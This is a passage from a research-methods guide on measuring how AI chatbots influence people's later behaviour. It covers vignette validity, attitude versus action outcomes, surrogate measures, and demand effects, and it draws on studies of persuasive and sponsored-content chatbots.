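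For research on lasting influence, the most serious limitation of recalled situations is that the conflict may already be over. A participant who apologized two years ago can still say that an apology is due, but has no reason to make another. If the other person has died or moved away, repair may be impossible. Researchers can reduce this problem by asking when the event happened, whether the two people are still in touch and whether anyone has apologized since. They should ask before the chat, so that the AI can't affect the answers. They should also either recruit only people whose conflict is unresolved or plan to analyze those people separately.

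### Imagined choices checked against real ones

Both of Cheng and colleagues' formats measured what people thought they should do, which can differ from what they later do. In the vignette experiments, people also wrote a message to the other person, but that person was imaginary. Half of the sycophancy group apologized or admitted fault, compared with 75% of the others. Research on hypothetical bias, the difference between choices people imagine and choices with real consequences, shows how far we can trust what people say they should do.

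The bias can be large. In *What we say and what we do* (FeldmanHall, Mobbs and colleagues, 2012), participants could spend up to £20 to protect a stranger from painful electric shocks and keep whatever they did not spend. The 26 people who only imagined this from a short text said they would keep £1.53 on average. The 20 people who had the money in hand and believed the shocks were real kept an average of £12.52. When the researchers asked 88 other people, 74% predicted that people would keep less when the stakes were real.

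FeldmanHall and colleagues then made the imagined version more like the real one in steps. They added detail to the text, then had people make 20 decisions on a computer, and finally let them meet the stranger and feel a mild shock themselves. People kept more money at each step. In the last version the money and the shocks were still imaginary, but people kept about as much as those with real money. The groups were too small to rule out a difference of a few pounds. Still, most of the original difference seems to have come from how little the short text conveyed, rather than from the choice being imaginary. A one-paragraph vignette about a quarrel may have the same weakness.

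People sometimes do more to limit harm when a choice is real than they say they would when it is imagined. In *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys*, participants either imagined or faced a choice between letting five mice receive a shock and pressing a button to shock one other mouse instead. Those who faced the choice did not know the shocks were fake. According to the British Psychological Society's *Psychology’s favourite moral thought experiment doesn’t predict real-world behaviour*, 34% of those who imagined the choice said they would not press the button, while 16% of those who faced it did not press it. Researchers therefore can't correct for hypothetical bias by shrinking every result by the same amount.

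People's hypothetical choices do not predict their real ones well. *Beyond Hypotheticals* describes an experiment in which 438 people had to decide whether two volunteers would get a painful shock or a third volunteer would get it instead. They had answered similar hypothetical questions two weeks earlier. In *What a real-life 'trolley problem' reveals about morality*, the social psychologist Dries Bostyn describes the link between their hypothetical answers and their real decisions as "only very modest".

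Some of these errors don't invalidate an experiment on AI influence. If everyone overstates their willingness to apologize by the same amount, the difference between the groups will still be right. Above all, the treatment effect in a vignette needs to match the effect of the same change in real life, and two large studies reached different conclusions about whether it does.

*Validating vignette and conjoint survey experiments against real-world behavior* (Hainmueller, Hangartner and Yamamoto, 2015) compared survey answers with real votes, an unusually good benchmark. Until 2003, some Swiss towns decided by secret ballot whether individual immigrants should become citizens, and voters received a leaflet about each applicant. Applicants from Turkey and Yugoslavia were about 15 to 19 percentage points more likely to be rejected than similar Dutch applicants. The researchers later showed 1,979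 Swiss citizens invented applicants with the same kinds of information. When people judged two applicants side by side in a table, the effects of origin, education and other traits were within 2 percentage points of those in the real votes, on average. But the survey implied that 21% of the actual applicants would be rejected, when the true figure was 37%.

The survey's format made a big difference. When people read about one applicant at a time in a paragraph, the format closest to the real leaflet, the survey found no clear penalty for any nationality. Hainmueller and colleagues think these people weren't paying attention, since 72% of them accepted every applicant they saw, compared with 56% of those who compared pairs in a table. A sample of university students and staff gave the least accurate results, with one estimate off by 28 points.

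Forster and Neugebauer (2024), in *Factorial Survey Experiments to Predict Real-World Behavior*, found a much worse match between survey answers and behavior. They sent 3,002 fictitious applications to German employers advertising apprenticeships. A Turkish name reduced the chance of an invitation by 7 percentage points. Eight weeks later they asked the same employers to judge almost identical applicants in a survey, and the 480 who completed it showed no such penalty.

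Employers may have hidden a prejudice they knew to be unacceptable, but that can't be the whole explanation, because the survey was also wrong about the effect of dropping out of college, a much less sensitive matter. It showed a 5-point penalty, while the real applications showed a slight advantage that could have been chance. The survey matched the real applications no better when Forster and Neugebauer looked only at employers who took their time or who seemed least concerned with making a good impression.

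None of these studies involved AI, and nobody knows which of them Cheng and colleagues' vignettes resemble more. But they show that vignettes don't always exaggerate effects, since the German survey missed a real one entirely. If a developer tests a chatbot on vignettes and finds no influence, that is therefore weak evidence that the chatbot has none. Nobody has checked either the vignette effect or the smaller effect on recalled conflicts against real apologies, so the smaller one shouldn't be assumed to be the true one.

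### Choosing a format

Vignettes are good enough for testing whether an AI behavior *can* change people's judgments, and for comparing many versions of a reply before choosing a few to study further. Forster and Neugebauer recommend keeping them for beliefs, attitudes and moral judgments, which is what researchers developed them to measure. They may also be the only acceptable option when the real situation would be dangerous, such as when a chatbot encourages someone to stop taking medication. Researchers can make vignettes more informative by including plenty of detail, checking that participants pay attention and recruiting people who face such decisions.

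Recalled scenarios are enough to test whether an effect survives when people know more about the situation than the AI does and care about who was right. They also suit subjects where researchers would not want to interfere with a pending decision. They don't support a claim that behavior changed unless the situation is still unresolved and the researchers follow up to find out what happened.

A team needs a live problem to support claims about what people later do. In the simplest kind, researchers give people a decision with small but real stakes, as Conlon and Schwardmann did when they asked people how much of $3 to give away. Everyone faces the same choice and the researchers see the outcome at once, but choices about $3 may not predict choices about a marriage or a mortgage well.

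The other kind is a problem participants bring with them, as in the UK AI Security Institute's trial of personal advice. The studies in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* also begin with a situation on which participants want advice. In one of these studies, participants report how they expect a conversation about it with someone close to them to go. If they haven't had that conversation yet, researchers could ask two weeks later whether they did.

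A team could turn the sycophancy experiment into a study of this kind by recruiting people who have quarreled in the past two weeks with someone they expect to see again. Before the chat, participants would describe the quarrel and say whether anyone had apologized yet. Two weeks later, everyone would answer the same questions about what had happened since, such as whether they had contacted the other person or apologized. The quarrels would vary widely, making the estimate less precise, so the team would need more participants than for a vignette study.

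A live study would also face an ethical problem that Cheng and colleagues avoided because they could tell participants right after the ratings that the chatbot's opinion had been assigned. In a live study, telling participants that early would probably weaken the effect being studied, but waiting two weeks would leave them acting on deliberately one-sided advice about a real relationship. Researchers can reduce the problem by comparing chatbots that people can already use, without changing their default behavior, and by excluding quarrels that involve violence or threats.

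## Choosing an outcome: attitudes, intentions or observed actions

Once participants have a decision to make, researchers must choose what to record. The outcomes that measure behavior best usually cost the most to collect. This table ranks common outcomes for the savings chatbot and similar studies, from furthest to closest to an action with real consequences.

| Outcome | How it can mislead | What it costs to collect |
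|---|---|---|
| Attitude ("Saving is important", 0 to 100) | A rating can change while behavior stays the same | Seconds per person |
| Intention ("I plan to save next month") | Many plans come to nothing, and some people act without a plan | Seconds per person |
| Self-reported action ("I saved last month") | People forget, exaggerate and disagree about what counts as saving | A second survey and the work of getting people back |
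| Signature or click | It takes little effort, so it may not predict harder actions | A working page and often a partner organization |
| Donation or purchase | People may spend a bonus from researchers more freely than their wages | The money itself, often about £1 per person |
| Administrative record, such as a bank statement | It misses actions elsewhere, such as savings at another bank | Consent, a data agreement and often months of waiting |

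The ranking is only a guide, since an honest report of having left a job says more about influence than a verified click.

Errors in self-reports distort the estimated effect least when the error rates are the same in every group. Suppose 40% of the treatment group and 30% of the control group save, and a fifth of the non-savers in each group say they saved. The reported figures will be 52% and 44%, which shrinks a 10-point effect to 8. If instead 30% of both groups save, but a fifth of the non-savers in the treatment group and a tenth in the control group say they saved, the reported figures will be 44% and 37%, a 7-point difference even though the treatment had no effect. Checking a random sample of reports from each group against bank records would reveal either problem.

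Asking about intentions can also change what people do. Williams, Fitzsimons and Block traced this effect to people not seeing the question as an attempt to persuade them (*When Consumers Do Not Recognize “Benign” Intention Questions as Persuasion Attempts*, 2004). If a survey question prompts some of the control group to save, the experiment will underestimate the chatbot's effect. A team mainly interested in saving can ask a random half of each group about their intentions and check whether asking changed how much they saved.

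### How much of a change in intention reaches behavior

People often fail to do what they intend, which psychologists call the intention-behavior gap. *Factors Affecting Intention to Receive and Self-Reported Receipt of 2009 Pandemic (H1N1)*, a study of flu vaccination in Hong Kong, cites an estimate that about 47% of people who intend to act do not. It is more useful for an experimenter to know how behavior changes when something changes people's intentions.

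*Does changing behavioral intentions engender behavior change?* (Webb and Sheeran, 2006) pooled 47 experiments that had randomly assigned people to a program and changed their intentions, to test whether their behavior changed too. *Attitudes, Intentions and Behavior Change* (Conner and Norman, 2025) compares the 2006 results with those of later meta-analyses. None of these reviews was about AI.

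| What the programs changed | Number of tests | Effect on intention or attitude (*d*) | Effect on behavior (*d*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intentions, various behaviors | 47 | 0.66 | 0.36 |
| Intentions, physical activity | 11 | 0.45 | 0.15 |
| Intentions, physical activity and diet | 25 | 0.64 | 0.41 |
| Attitudes, various behaviors | 87 | 0.47 | 0.38 |

In the top row, the effect on behavior is about half the effect on intention, but this ratio would be a poor rule for converting one into the other. The reviews included only experiments with a clear effect on intentions or attitudes, and some of those effects were probably overestimates that met this criterion by chance. The reviews didn't select experiments for their effect on behavior, so selection may explain part of the difference between the columns.

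The rule also fails for programs that barely changed intentions. Webb and Sheeran found 15 of these, with an average effect of 0.07 on intention but 0.20 on behavior. The 47 programs that succeeded in changing intentions had an average effect that was 0.59 larger on intention but only 0.16 larger on behavior, about a quarter as much. Some programs evidently change behavior by other routes, such as making people more confident that they can act. A chatbot could also change behavior without changing intentions.

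Still, programs that changed intentions more also tended to change behavior more. The correlation between the two effects was 0.57 across the 47 tests and 0.50 in the physical activity review. A correlation of 0.57 means that differences in the effect on intention account for about a third of the variation in the effect on behavior.

The gap was smaller for actions people had more control over, and larger for habits. Effects on behavior were larger when the follow-up came within about 11 weeks. Conner and Norman report that changes in intention tended to have larger effects on objective measures of behavior than on self-reports, so self-reports do not always exaggerate the effect.

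### Persuading people to sign real petitions

*Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) measured both attitudes and actions in two experiments with 14,779 UK adults, some of whom took part in both experiments. A computer assigned each participant one of eight real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament, voting reform and the treatment of pigs. Most participants then talked with a chatbot instructed to get them to sign without revealing its aim. About a fifth, the control group, chatted with an AI about a neutral topic such as recycling. The conversations lasted seven minutes on average.

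Afterwards, participants rated their support for the petition again and said whether they wanted to sign it. Anyone who said yes could continue to a signing page, enter a name and email address, agree to receive emails from the campaign and click to sign. People could stop at any point, and the researchers counted only those who finished every step.

A signature is much better evidence than an answer to whether someone would sign, because signing had a small but real consequence. However, the researchers kept no copy of the names and addresses sent to the petition website, so they could not check who had signed, and a false name would presumably have counted. A later study could use a separate signing link for each group and ask the campaign how many signers had confirmed their email address.

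Talking with the persuasive chatbot raised petition signing by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in the next. Hackenburg and colleagues changed most of the AI models, two of the petitions and most of the instructions between the two experiments. One set of instructions, which told the model to supply facts about the issue, appeared in both. Its effect rose from about 12 points to 16, so the new instructions probably don't explain the whole increase.

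The earlier experiment also had three tasks involving money for the organization behind the petition.

| Task | Effect of the persuasive chat |
|---|---|
| Give away any part of a bonus of £0.50 to £4 | 8p more, or 4.9 points more of the bonus |
| Click a screen up to 100 times, earning 3p per click for the organization | 2.3 more clicks, worth about 7p |
| Leave the money raised with the organization or switch it to GiveWell, which evaluates charities | 11.3 points more likely to leave it |

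The clicking result is the weakest because it was no longer statistically significant without a petition about child poverty. In the later experiment, people who had talked with the persuasive chatbot were 6.1 percentage points more likely to direct 25p to the petition's organization rather than elsewhere.

The later experiment compared eight strategies, with about 1,000 people assigned to each. In one, the chatbot helped people plan when, where and how they would act, and in another it led them through a series of growing commitments. Three appealed to emotion, to regret or to people's view of themselves, and two gave facts, either about the issue or about what one person's action could achieve. In the eighth, the model could choose any of these techniques. Letting the model choose raised signing the most, by 23.7 points, followed by planning at 21.2 and commitments at 20.6. Giving facts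 about the issue raised it the least, by 16.2 points.

Chance could easily produce the 2.5-point difference between the top two strategies with groups of this size. It is a less likely explanation for the full range of 7.5 points, and a test across all eight strategies found real differences. But the weakest strategy still achieved about two-thirds as much as the strongest. O'Keefe and Hoeken (2021) reviewed 1,149 studies of ordinary messages and reached a similar conclusion in *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness*. For many purposes, whether people talk with a persuasive chatbot at all probably matters more than which of these strategies it uses.

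### Do effects on attitudes predict effects on actions?

Hackenburg and colleagues concluded that the chatbots' effects on attitudes and on actions were uncorrelated. The correlation between the average effect on support for a petition and the average effect on signing it was 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and instructions in one experiment, and 0.18 across the eight strategies in the other.

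Despite the thousands of participants, these correlations rest on only 15 and 8 data points. To calculate a 95% interval for a correlation *r* from *n* points, statisticians convert it to *z* = arctanh(*r*), go 1.96/√(*n* − 3) either way and convert the ends back. With 15 points, this gives

0.05 ± 1.96/√12 = −0.52 to 0.62,

which converts back to correlations from −0.47 to 0.55. With 8 points, the interval runs from −0.60 to 0.79. Both intervals include the 0.50 from the physical activity review. Chance also affects each data point. In the earlier experiment, each combination had only about 430 people, enough for its effect on signing to be off by 2 points or more through luck alone. Errors like this tend to pull a correlation towards zero.

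The experiments therefore can't show that effects on attitudes and actions are unrelated, but other results show that a larger effect on attitudes doesn't always come with a larger effect on actions. In the earlier experiment, instructions to give facts about the issue raised support by 0.20 standard deviations, compared with 0.07 for a varied set of other instructions, but the effects on signing were similar, at about 12 and 13 points. Combinations from which people said they had learned more also changed attitudes more (a correlation of 0.87) but did not increase signing more (−0.15). Chance can't easily explain the difference between these correlations, even with only 15 combinations.

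The chatbots' effects may also have depended on people's existing views. In an exploratory analysis, attitudes changed mainly among people who had not already supported the petition, while signing rose mainly among those who had. Someone who already opposes facial recognition has little reason to change their rating, but may never have looked for a petition against it.

Evidence from other research suggests that attitudes and intentions are often a better guide than this. O'Keefe (2021), in *Persuasive Message Pretesting Using Non-Behavioral Outcomes*, compared 22 kinds of message variation across 317 studies and found that the relative success of messages was very similar whether researchers measured attitudes, intentions or behavior. He recommends using intentions to choose between messages. But if most variations make little difference to any outcome, as he and Hoeken found, the averages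 for different outcomes will agree partly because they are all close to zero. Their agreement is then weaker evidence that the outcomes would agree in a single new comparison.

In one large comparison between AI and people, the results for attitudes and behavior both favored AI. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with professional canvassers from a UK fundraising firm. AI changed political attitudes by 5.9 points more than the canvassers did, and in a separate experiment with 2,888 people, it also raised more money for Save the Children. Akbulut and colleagues found some agreement between effects on beliefs and effects on behavior across topics. When they told a model to manipulate people, the effects on both beliefs and money were largest in finance. The odds of strengthening a belief (the share who did divided by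 the share who did not) were 4.76 times those in the control group, while the odds for the task involving money were only 1.52 times as high. For public policy and health, the effects on money were too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

The most serious risk of measuring only attitudes is wrongly concluding that a chatbot has no effect on behavior. Some of the eight strategies had no significant effect on support for the petition, yet all of them raised signing by at least 16 points. A developer who tested one of those strategies only with an attitude scale could have declared it harmless. Attitude scores are also a risky way to choose which version of a chatbot most needs further testing, because presenting facts about the issue did well on attitudes but raised signing the least.

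A clear effect on attitudes is evidence that the AI influenced people, but it does not show how much their behavior will change. In the health reviews, effects on behavior were smaller than effects on intentions. In the later petition experiment, however, the standardized effect was larger on signing (at least 0.39) than on support (0.15). The chatbot had asked people to sign, and they could do so within minutes.

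Sometimes an attitude or intention matters in itself. A chatbot that leaves people believing a false story about vaccines has done some harm even if none of them currently has a vaccination decision to make. In *Reply to Dablander et al*, Sinclair, Cosme and colleagues (2025) defend a study of climate messages that measured intentions, arguing that changing behavior is not the only valid goal. That is reasonable if the study's conclusions are limited to the attitudes or intentions it measured.

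### Cheap actions and costly ones

Effects on a choice that costs people nothing can be much larger than effects on one that costs them money a minute later. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 frequent e-book readers choose a free book, after secretly marking a random fifth of the catalog as sponsored. Of those using a search page that placed sponsored books near the top, 22.4% chose one, compared with 61.2% of those using a chatbot instructed to promote them. The researchers then offered everyone $1 instead of the book, so keeping it meant giving up money. Between 30% and 39% of each group kept their book, with no significant difference between groups.

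Salvi and colleagues take this as a sign of real conviction, since people whom the chatbot had steered valued their books about as much as others did. It also means the chatbot did not detectably increase people's desire to own a book. If people kept sponsored and unsponsored books at the same rate of about 35%, roughly 21% of the chatbot group and 8% of the search group took home a sponsored book. The experiment would have missed that difference if it had recorded only whether people kept their book, and it would have overstated how well the chatbot sold books if it had recorded only which one they chose.

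Researchers need to test the size of the stake in advance. When Salvi and colleagues offered $2 in a pilot, almost everyone took the cash instead of keeping the book, which would have made any effect hard to detect. At $1, about 35% kept the book.

Researchers should also avoid comparing actions that the AI promoted with actions it did not. In the petition experiments, the chatbots had instructions to get signatures, and donations rose by only 4.9 points of the bonus. One might conclude that AI has trouble getting people to part with money. But the AI in the Save the Children experiment had instructions to ask for donations, and it raised them by 21.3 points of a £1 bonus over the control group, compared with 6.6 for the canvassers. The two studies also differed in their models and causes, so the change of goal may explain only part of the increase. (About 4.5 months later, the AI no longer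 had a detectable effect on a new donation decision.)

The average donation can rise because more people give or because donors give more. Compared with the canvassers, AI raised the share of people who gave anything by 6.0 percentage points and the average gift among donors by 12.9 percentage points of the bonus. A study that recorded only whether people donated would have missed much of AI's advantage.

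Hypothetical stakes cost even less, but people treat imagined money differently from real money, as the experiments on electric shocks showed. A donation is a real sacrifice only if participants lose the money and believe that the charity exists. Researchers can randomly vary the size of the bonus to test whether an effect changes with the stakes. The petition researchers did this and found an effect of 12p among people with bonuses of £2 or £4, or about 4% of the average bonus in those groups. The effect therefore grew in pence but not as a share of the bonus.

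### When an early measure can replace a later action

Suppose the savings company cares about bank balances after six months but has to decide about its chatbot in two weeks. It might use people's intentions to save as a surrogate outcome, an early measure that stands in for a later one. Intentions are a fully valid surrogate only if the chatbot affects saving entirely through them, and if a given intention leads to the same amount of saving with or without the chatbot.

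Either condition can fail. The chatbot might help someone set up an automatic transfer, which would raise her saving even if her intentions stayed the same. Or it might persuade people to make ambitious plans they can't afford, which would raise their intentions without raising their saving. In the HPV vaccine trial, chatbots and official material all raised parents' intentions to vaccinate, but none increased reported vaccination.

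A correlation across people is not enough to show that a surrogate works. In *Inconsistency between words and deeds*, Yang, Li and Liu (2025) found a correlation of 0.41 between intending to exercise and exercising, across 47,548 people. But *The Intention-Behavior Gap*, a review of this research, points out that how well a factor predicts behavior does not show how much changing that factor would change behavior. For example, enjoying exercise may lead fit people both to plan it and to do it.

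In *The Bots of Persuasion* (Genç, Gu and colleagues, 2026), 360 people each talked with one of eight charity chatbots that differed in personality. People's trust in the chatbot predicted their donation decisions. Yet the pessimistic chatbots were trusted less and, if anything, got larger donations. With about 45 people per chatbot, the result for donations is uncertain, but a team using trust as a surrogate for donations could easily have picked the wrong chatbot.

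To validate a surrogate, researchers need experiments that measure both outcomes.

1. Choose an early measure that names the same action and period as the later one. "I will put aside £50 by the end of June" is better than "saving matters to me".
2. Test many versions of the chatbot against a control group, recording intentions at once and bank balances after six months.
3. For each version, estimate both treatment effects, then fit a line that predicts the effect on saving from the effect on intentions. The analysis should allow for the uncertainty in both.
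4. Use the line to predict the effect of new versions before their bank data arrive, and see how far off the predictions are.
5. Repeat the check when the model, the users or the action changes substantially.

Suppose the line predicts that a version with no effect on intentions will raise the share of savers by 1 point, and that each 10-point rise in intentions adds another 4 points. A new version that raises intentions by 10 points should then raise the share of savers by 5 points. If earlier predictions were often off by 4 points, the likely range is 1 to 9 points. That may be enough to conclude that the chatbot helps, but not that it will beat a leaflet with an effect of 4 points.

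This takes many more versions than most studies include. Even with 30 versions, an observed correlation of 0.5 would have a 95% interval of about 0.17 to 0.73. A single company will rarely run that many six-month trials, but several teams could pool their results if they used the same questions and outcomes.

Until such a check exists, a team can use intentions to screen many versions and then measure saving for a smaller set. That set should include some versions that scored poorly on intentions, because the team would otherwise miss any version that changes behavior without changing intentions.

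## Detecting answers given to please the researcher

A donation costs real money, but a participant may give it because the researchers seem to want it. Psychologists call this a demand effect, meaning that participants change their answers or actions because of what they think the researchers expect. In the savings study, it would lead some people to save for a reason that ordinary customers don't have.

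### Orne's good subject

*On the social psychology of the psychological experiment* (Orne, 1962) describes a search for a task so pointless that volunteers would refuse to do it. An experimenter gave people a stack of about 2,000 sheets of random digits, each requiring 224 additions, took away their watches and left. The experimenter gave up after five and a half hours, before the volunteers did. Other volunteers worked for hours although a card told them to tear each finished sheet into at least 32 pieces. They said afterwards that they had thought it was an endurance test or something similar. Each group had just three or four people, so these trials only illustrate how far volunteers will go.

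Orne's explanation was that volunteers want the study to succeed and to be a "good subject". They look for clues to its purpose in the recruitment notice, the setting and the procedure, then act in a way that supports the hypothesis, often without realizing it. He suspected that clues affect behavior most when they hint at the purpose without making it obvious. People who see exactly what the researchers hope for may try so hard to be honest that they bias the result in the opposite direction.

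Chatbot studies contain many such clues. After seven minutes with a chatbot that keeps returning to one petition, most people can probably guess what the study is about, even if the chatbot never says. Asking for the same rating before and after the chat reveals more. Orne remarked that anyone who takes a test twice with something in between knows that the researchers expect a change. Many participants are also practiced survey takers with a reputation to protect. On Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, researchers often accept only workers with an approval rating above 95%, as de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth did in *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand* (2018).

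Random assignment does not solve the problem, because the treatment itself can provide the clues. In the model that de Quidt and colleagues use,

measured effect = true effect + demand effect in the treatment group − demand effect in the control group.

Like errors in self-reports, demand effects cancel out if they are equal in both groups. If the chatbot group alone saves an extra £1 to please the researchers, the experiment overestimates the chatbot's effect by £1. The bias can also hide an effect, because participants who think a company wants to show that its chatbot is harmless may play down how much it influenced them.

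### Putting bounds on the effect

De Quidt and colleagues create demand effects on purpose and measure how much they change the result. Suppose that after the chat, each participant in the savings study divides a £10 bonus between cash and an account they can't touch for a month.

1. Run the experiment as usual, with a chatbot group and a control group.
2. Add two more versions of each group. Just before the decision, one version reads that the researchers expect people who see these instructions to save more than they normally would. The other reads that they expect people to save less.
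3. For the lower bound, take the chatbot group that read "less" and subtract the control group that read "more".
4. For the upper bound, take the chatbot group that read "more" and subtract the control group that read "less".

| Average amount saved | Read "less" | No hint | Read "more" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot group | £5.30 | £5.60 | £5.80 |
| Control group | £4.30 | £4.40 | £4.70 |

The ordinary comparison gives an effect of £1.20. The upper bound is £5.80 − £4.30 = £1.50, and the lower bound is £5.30 − £4.70 = £0.60, so half of the measured effect remains even in the least favorable case.

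The bounds are estimates. With 500 people in each group and a spread of £3, each bound has a standard error of √(3²/500 + 3²/500), or about £0.19. Extending each bound outward by 1.96 standard errors gives a cautious interval from £0.23 to £1.87, which still excludes zero. The six groups require 3,000 people instead of 1,000. A cheaper version repeats the decision at the end of the study, with a hint, and pays out one of the two decisions at random. De Quidt and colleagues got similar results this way.

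The method assumes that people tend to follow the hint rather than defy it. De Quidt and colleagues had people decide twice, with a strongly worded hint the second time. About 65% moved in the direction of the hint, 30% did not move and 5% moved the other way.

It also assumes that people learn at least as much about the researchers' wishes from the hint as from the rest of the study. This is harder to achieve with a chatbot, because after twenty minutes of encouragement to save, one sentence may not convince anyone that the researchers expect less saving. The team should ask participants afterwards what they think the researchers expected. If most people in the chatbot group who read the "less" hint still answer "more", the true effect could be below £0.60. The team could then try the stronger wording used by de Quidt and colleagues, who told people they would "do us a favor" by choosing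 a higher or lower amount.

De Quidt and colleagues tried both wordings on about 19,000 people in 11 standard tasks, such as sharing money with a stranger. The gap between people who got opposite hints averaged 0.13 standard deviations with the mild wording and 0.6 with the strong one. In one task, people alternately pressed two keys for ten minutes, either for a cent per 100 points or for no extra pay. The bounds on the effect of pay ran from 0.67 to 0.75 standard deviations with mild hints and from 0.23 to 1.21 with strong ones. Both ranges exclude zero, so pay clearly mattered. But a range as wide as the second would include zero if the effect were 0.2, about the size of many effects in research on AI influence.

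### What happens when people know the hypothesis

Direct tests of demand effects in online studies have mostly been reassuring. *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments* (Mummolo and Peterson, 2018) repeated five well-known political science experiments in surveys of more than 12,000 people. One tested whether people prefer news from an outlet that favors their party. The researchers told randomly chosen participants the hypothesis and compared the treatment effect among them with the effect among everyone else. Knowing the hypothesis did not increase the effect. In one survey, they told different groups to expect opposite results, and neither group's results shifted toward what it had been told to expect.

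Mummolo and Peterson then offered some people a bonus of 25 cents for answers that supported the hypothesis. On Mechanical Turk, the bonus increased the effect by 14 percentage points in one experiment and by about 5 in another. In samples from a survey company, even this incentive made no detectable difference.

Woodley, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion in *No Evidence of Experimenter Demand Effects in Three Online Psychology Experiments*. They ran three preregistered experiments with 2,254 people on Prolific, a website that recruits paid research participants. In one, people shared money. In another, they judged a moral dilemma. In the third, the researchers tried to change people's attitudes towards a group. Learning the hypothesis changed what people thought the study was about but had no detectable effect on their behavior, judgments or attitudes. The attitude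 experiment is the most relevant to AI persuasion, because its purpose would have been about as easy to guess as that of an AI persuasion experiment.

Other research has found demand effects, though they are usually small. *A meta-analysis of the impact and heterogeneity of explicit demand characteristics* combined 252 results from 52 studies in which researchers deliberately gave people cues about the hypothesis. On average, the cues moved answers towards the hypothesis by 0.21 standard deviations. The results varied so much that a new study could plausibly find anything from a shift of 0.46 standard deviations away from the hypothesis to 0.89 towards it.

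In *The Effect of Experimenter Demand on Inference*, Winichakul, Lezama and colleagues (2024) tested what a dishonest researcher could achieve by asking the treatment and control groups, as a favor, to behave in opposite ways. They used four standard findings in behavioral economics, with students and two online samples. The requests never removed or reversed an expected difference between the groups, but in the large online samples they produced a difference where there should have been none.

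A demand effect is therefore more likely to create a small false result than to account for a large one, and some important AI effects are small. Mummolo and Peterson calculated that people who work out the hypothesis might, at worst, inflate an effect by two or three points on a 100-point scale. Their underlying estimate was not statistically distinguishable from zero, and they consider such a bias harmless in most studies. But a bias of that size would be as large as some of the effects in *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues*, in which chatbots argued for a candidate in the 2024 US presidential election. A referee for that study put the shifts at two to three points, also on a 100-point scale.

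### Do these findings apply to long conversations?

Neither Mummolo and Peterson nor Woodley and colleagues had people talk with an AI, and some likely reasons for their results may not apply when people do. One such reason is inattention, since many of Mummolo and Peterson's participants could not pick the hypothesis from a list minutes after reading it. The blog post *hey participants in survey experiments arent paying attention* (2019) discusses a critic's suggestion that inattention alone explains the lack of demand effects. People who chat with an AI for twenty minutes have to read and reply, so they are less likely to miss the study's purpose. In de Quidt and colleagues' sample of the general US population, attentive people followed hints more than inattentive ones.

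Mummolo and Peterson also argue that online surveys are safer than laboratory studies because no experimenter is there to give clues through tone or manner. A chatbot partly restores that social contact, since it can praise a participant's plans or keep returning to a subject, and some participants may want to please it. If customers would also save more to please the chatbot, that wish is part of its influence, and whether it biases the result depends on what the team wants to know. De Quidt and colleagues make a similar point about bonuses at work, which may work partly by showing employees what the boss wants. A wish to please the researchers is not part of the chatbot's influence, because customers outside the study wouldn't have it.

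The evidence makes it unlikely that demand effects explain most of a large change in behavior, such as the rise in signatures in the petition experiments. It is much less reassuring about a two-point shift in attitude after a long chat. In a recent overview, *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?*, de Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson (2026) conclude that good design is normally enough and that bounds work well where doubts remain. A team studying long conversations has good reason for such doubts, and could save money by adding the hints to only one or two of its groups.

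### Making the purpose harder to guess

A cover story gives participants another explanation for the study. Mummolo and Peterson mention one researcher who presented a study of racial attitudes as being about "people and places in the news". The savings team could say it was testing how easy chatbots are to use. A cover story needs extra questions to make it believable, and participants who don't believe it will guess the study's purpose themselves. Their guesses may differ between groups. Mummolo and Peterson doubt that cover stories are usually worth the effort if they are only meant to prevent demand effects.

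Presenting the follow-up as a separate survey is more useful in research on lasting influence. The savings team could send it under another name and put the question about saving among others on health and housing. This makes the survey longer, and the team needs permission to link people's answers to those they gave in the original study. Some participants will recognize the question anyway.

If the measured behavior costs people money, they have a reason not to act just to please the researchers, but small amounts may not be enough. In de Quidt and colleagues' experiments, hints had about the same effect whether people had around $1 at stake or the money was imaginary. In the key-pressing task, by contrast, strong hints had about 3.5 times as much effect on unpaid people as on people who earned money for each point. So a donation from a £1 bonus is still open to demand effects, and raising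 the stakes for thousands of people is expensive.

Leaving out the rating before the chat removes one of the clearest clues to what the study is testing, but it makes the estimate less precise. If that rating has a correlation of 0.8 with the final one, it accounts for 0.8², or 64%, of the variation in final ratings. Without it, the team would need almost three times as many people for an equally precise estimate. As a compromise, the team can skip the first rating for a random part of each group and check whether the chatbot's effect is similar there.

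Some researchers consider even this unnecessary. *repeated measure designs in survey experiments* describes six experiments from which Clifford, Sheagley and Piston concluded that asking the same question before and after the treatment does little to distort effects. All six used convenience samples of fairly experienced survey takers, so a company testing its own customers should be more careful.

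The control chat matters too, because people may behave differently if they realize they are in the control group. Orne showed this by having people in two groups spend four hours alone in a comfortable, well-lit room with ice water and a sandwich. People in one group signed alarming release forms and had a red panic button. Those in the other group had no button and knew they were the controls for a study of sensory deprivation. Neither group was deprived of anything, yet on 13 of 14 measures, the people with the button showed more of the effects that researchers had attributed to deprivation.

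A chat about hobbies may feel like a control in the same way. Giving the hobby chatbot a goal, such as getting people to join a club, would make it feel more purposeful, but people would still have no reason to think the researchers want them to save. A better match would be a chatbot that also introduces itself as a savings assistant but only explains how banks set interest rates. But this chat might itself encourage saving, which would make the chatbot being tested look less influential than it is.

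To check whether participants guessed the study's purpose, the team can ask them at the very end what they thought it was about. Orne recommends starting with an open question and not accepting "I don't know", since people may pretend not to have guessed so that their answers still count. He also suggests describing the whole procedure to people who have not taken part and asking how they would have responded. If their answers match the real results, a demand effect is a possible explanation, but they may also have judged accurately how persuasive the chatbot would be.

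### Deception and debriefing

Researchers can hide a hypothesis without lying. *On the (Mis)Use of Deception in Web-Based Research* quotes the view that keeping quiet about the hypothesis or the range of treatments should not count as deception. By this standard, researchers could honestly describe the savings study as research on how people talk with AI about money, but not as a test of typing speed.

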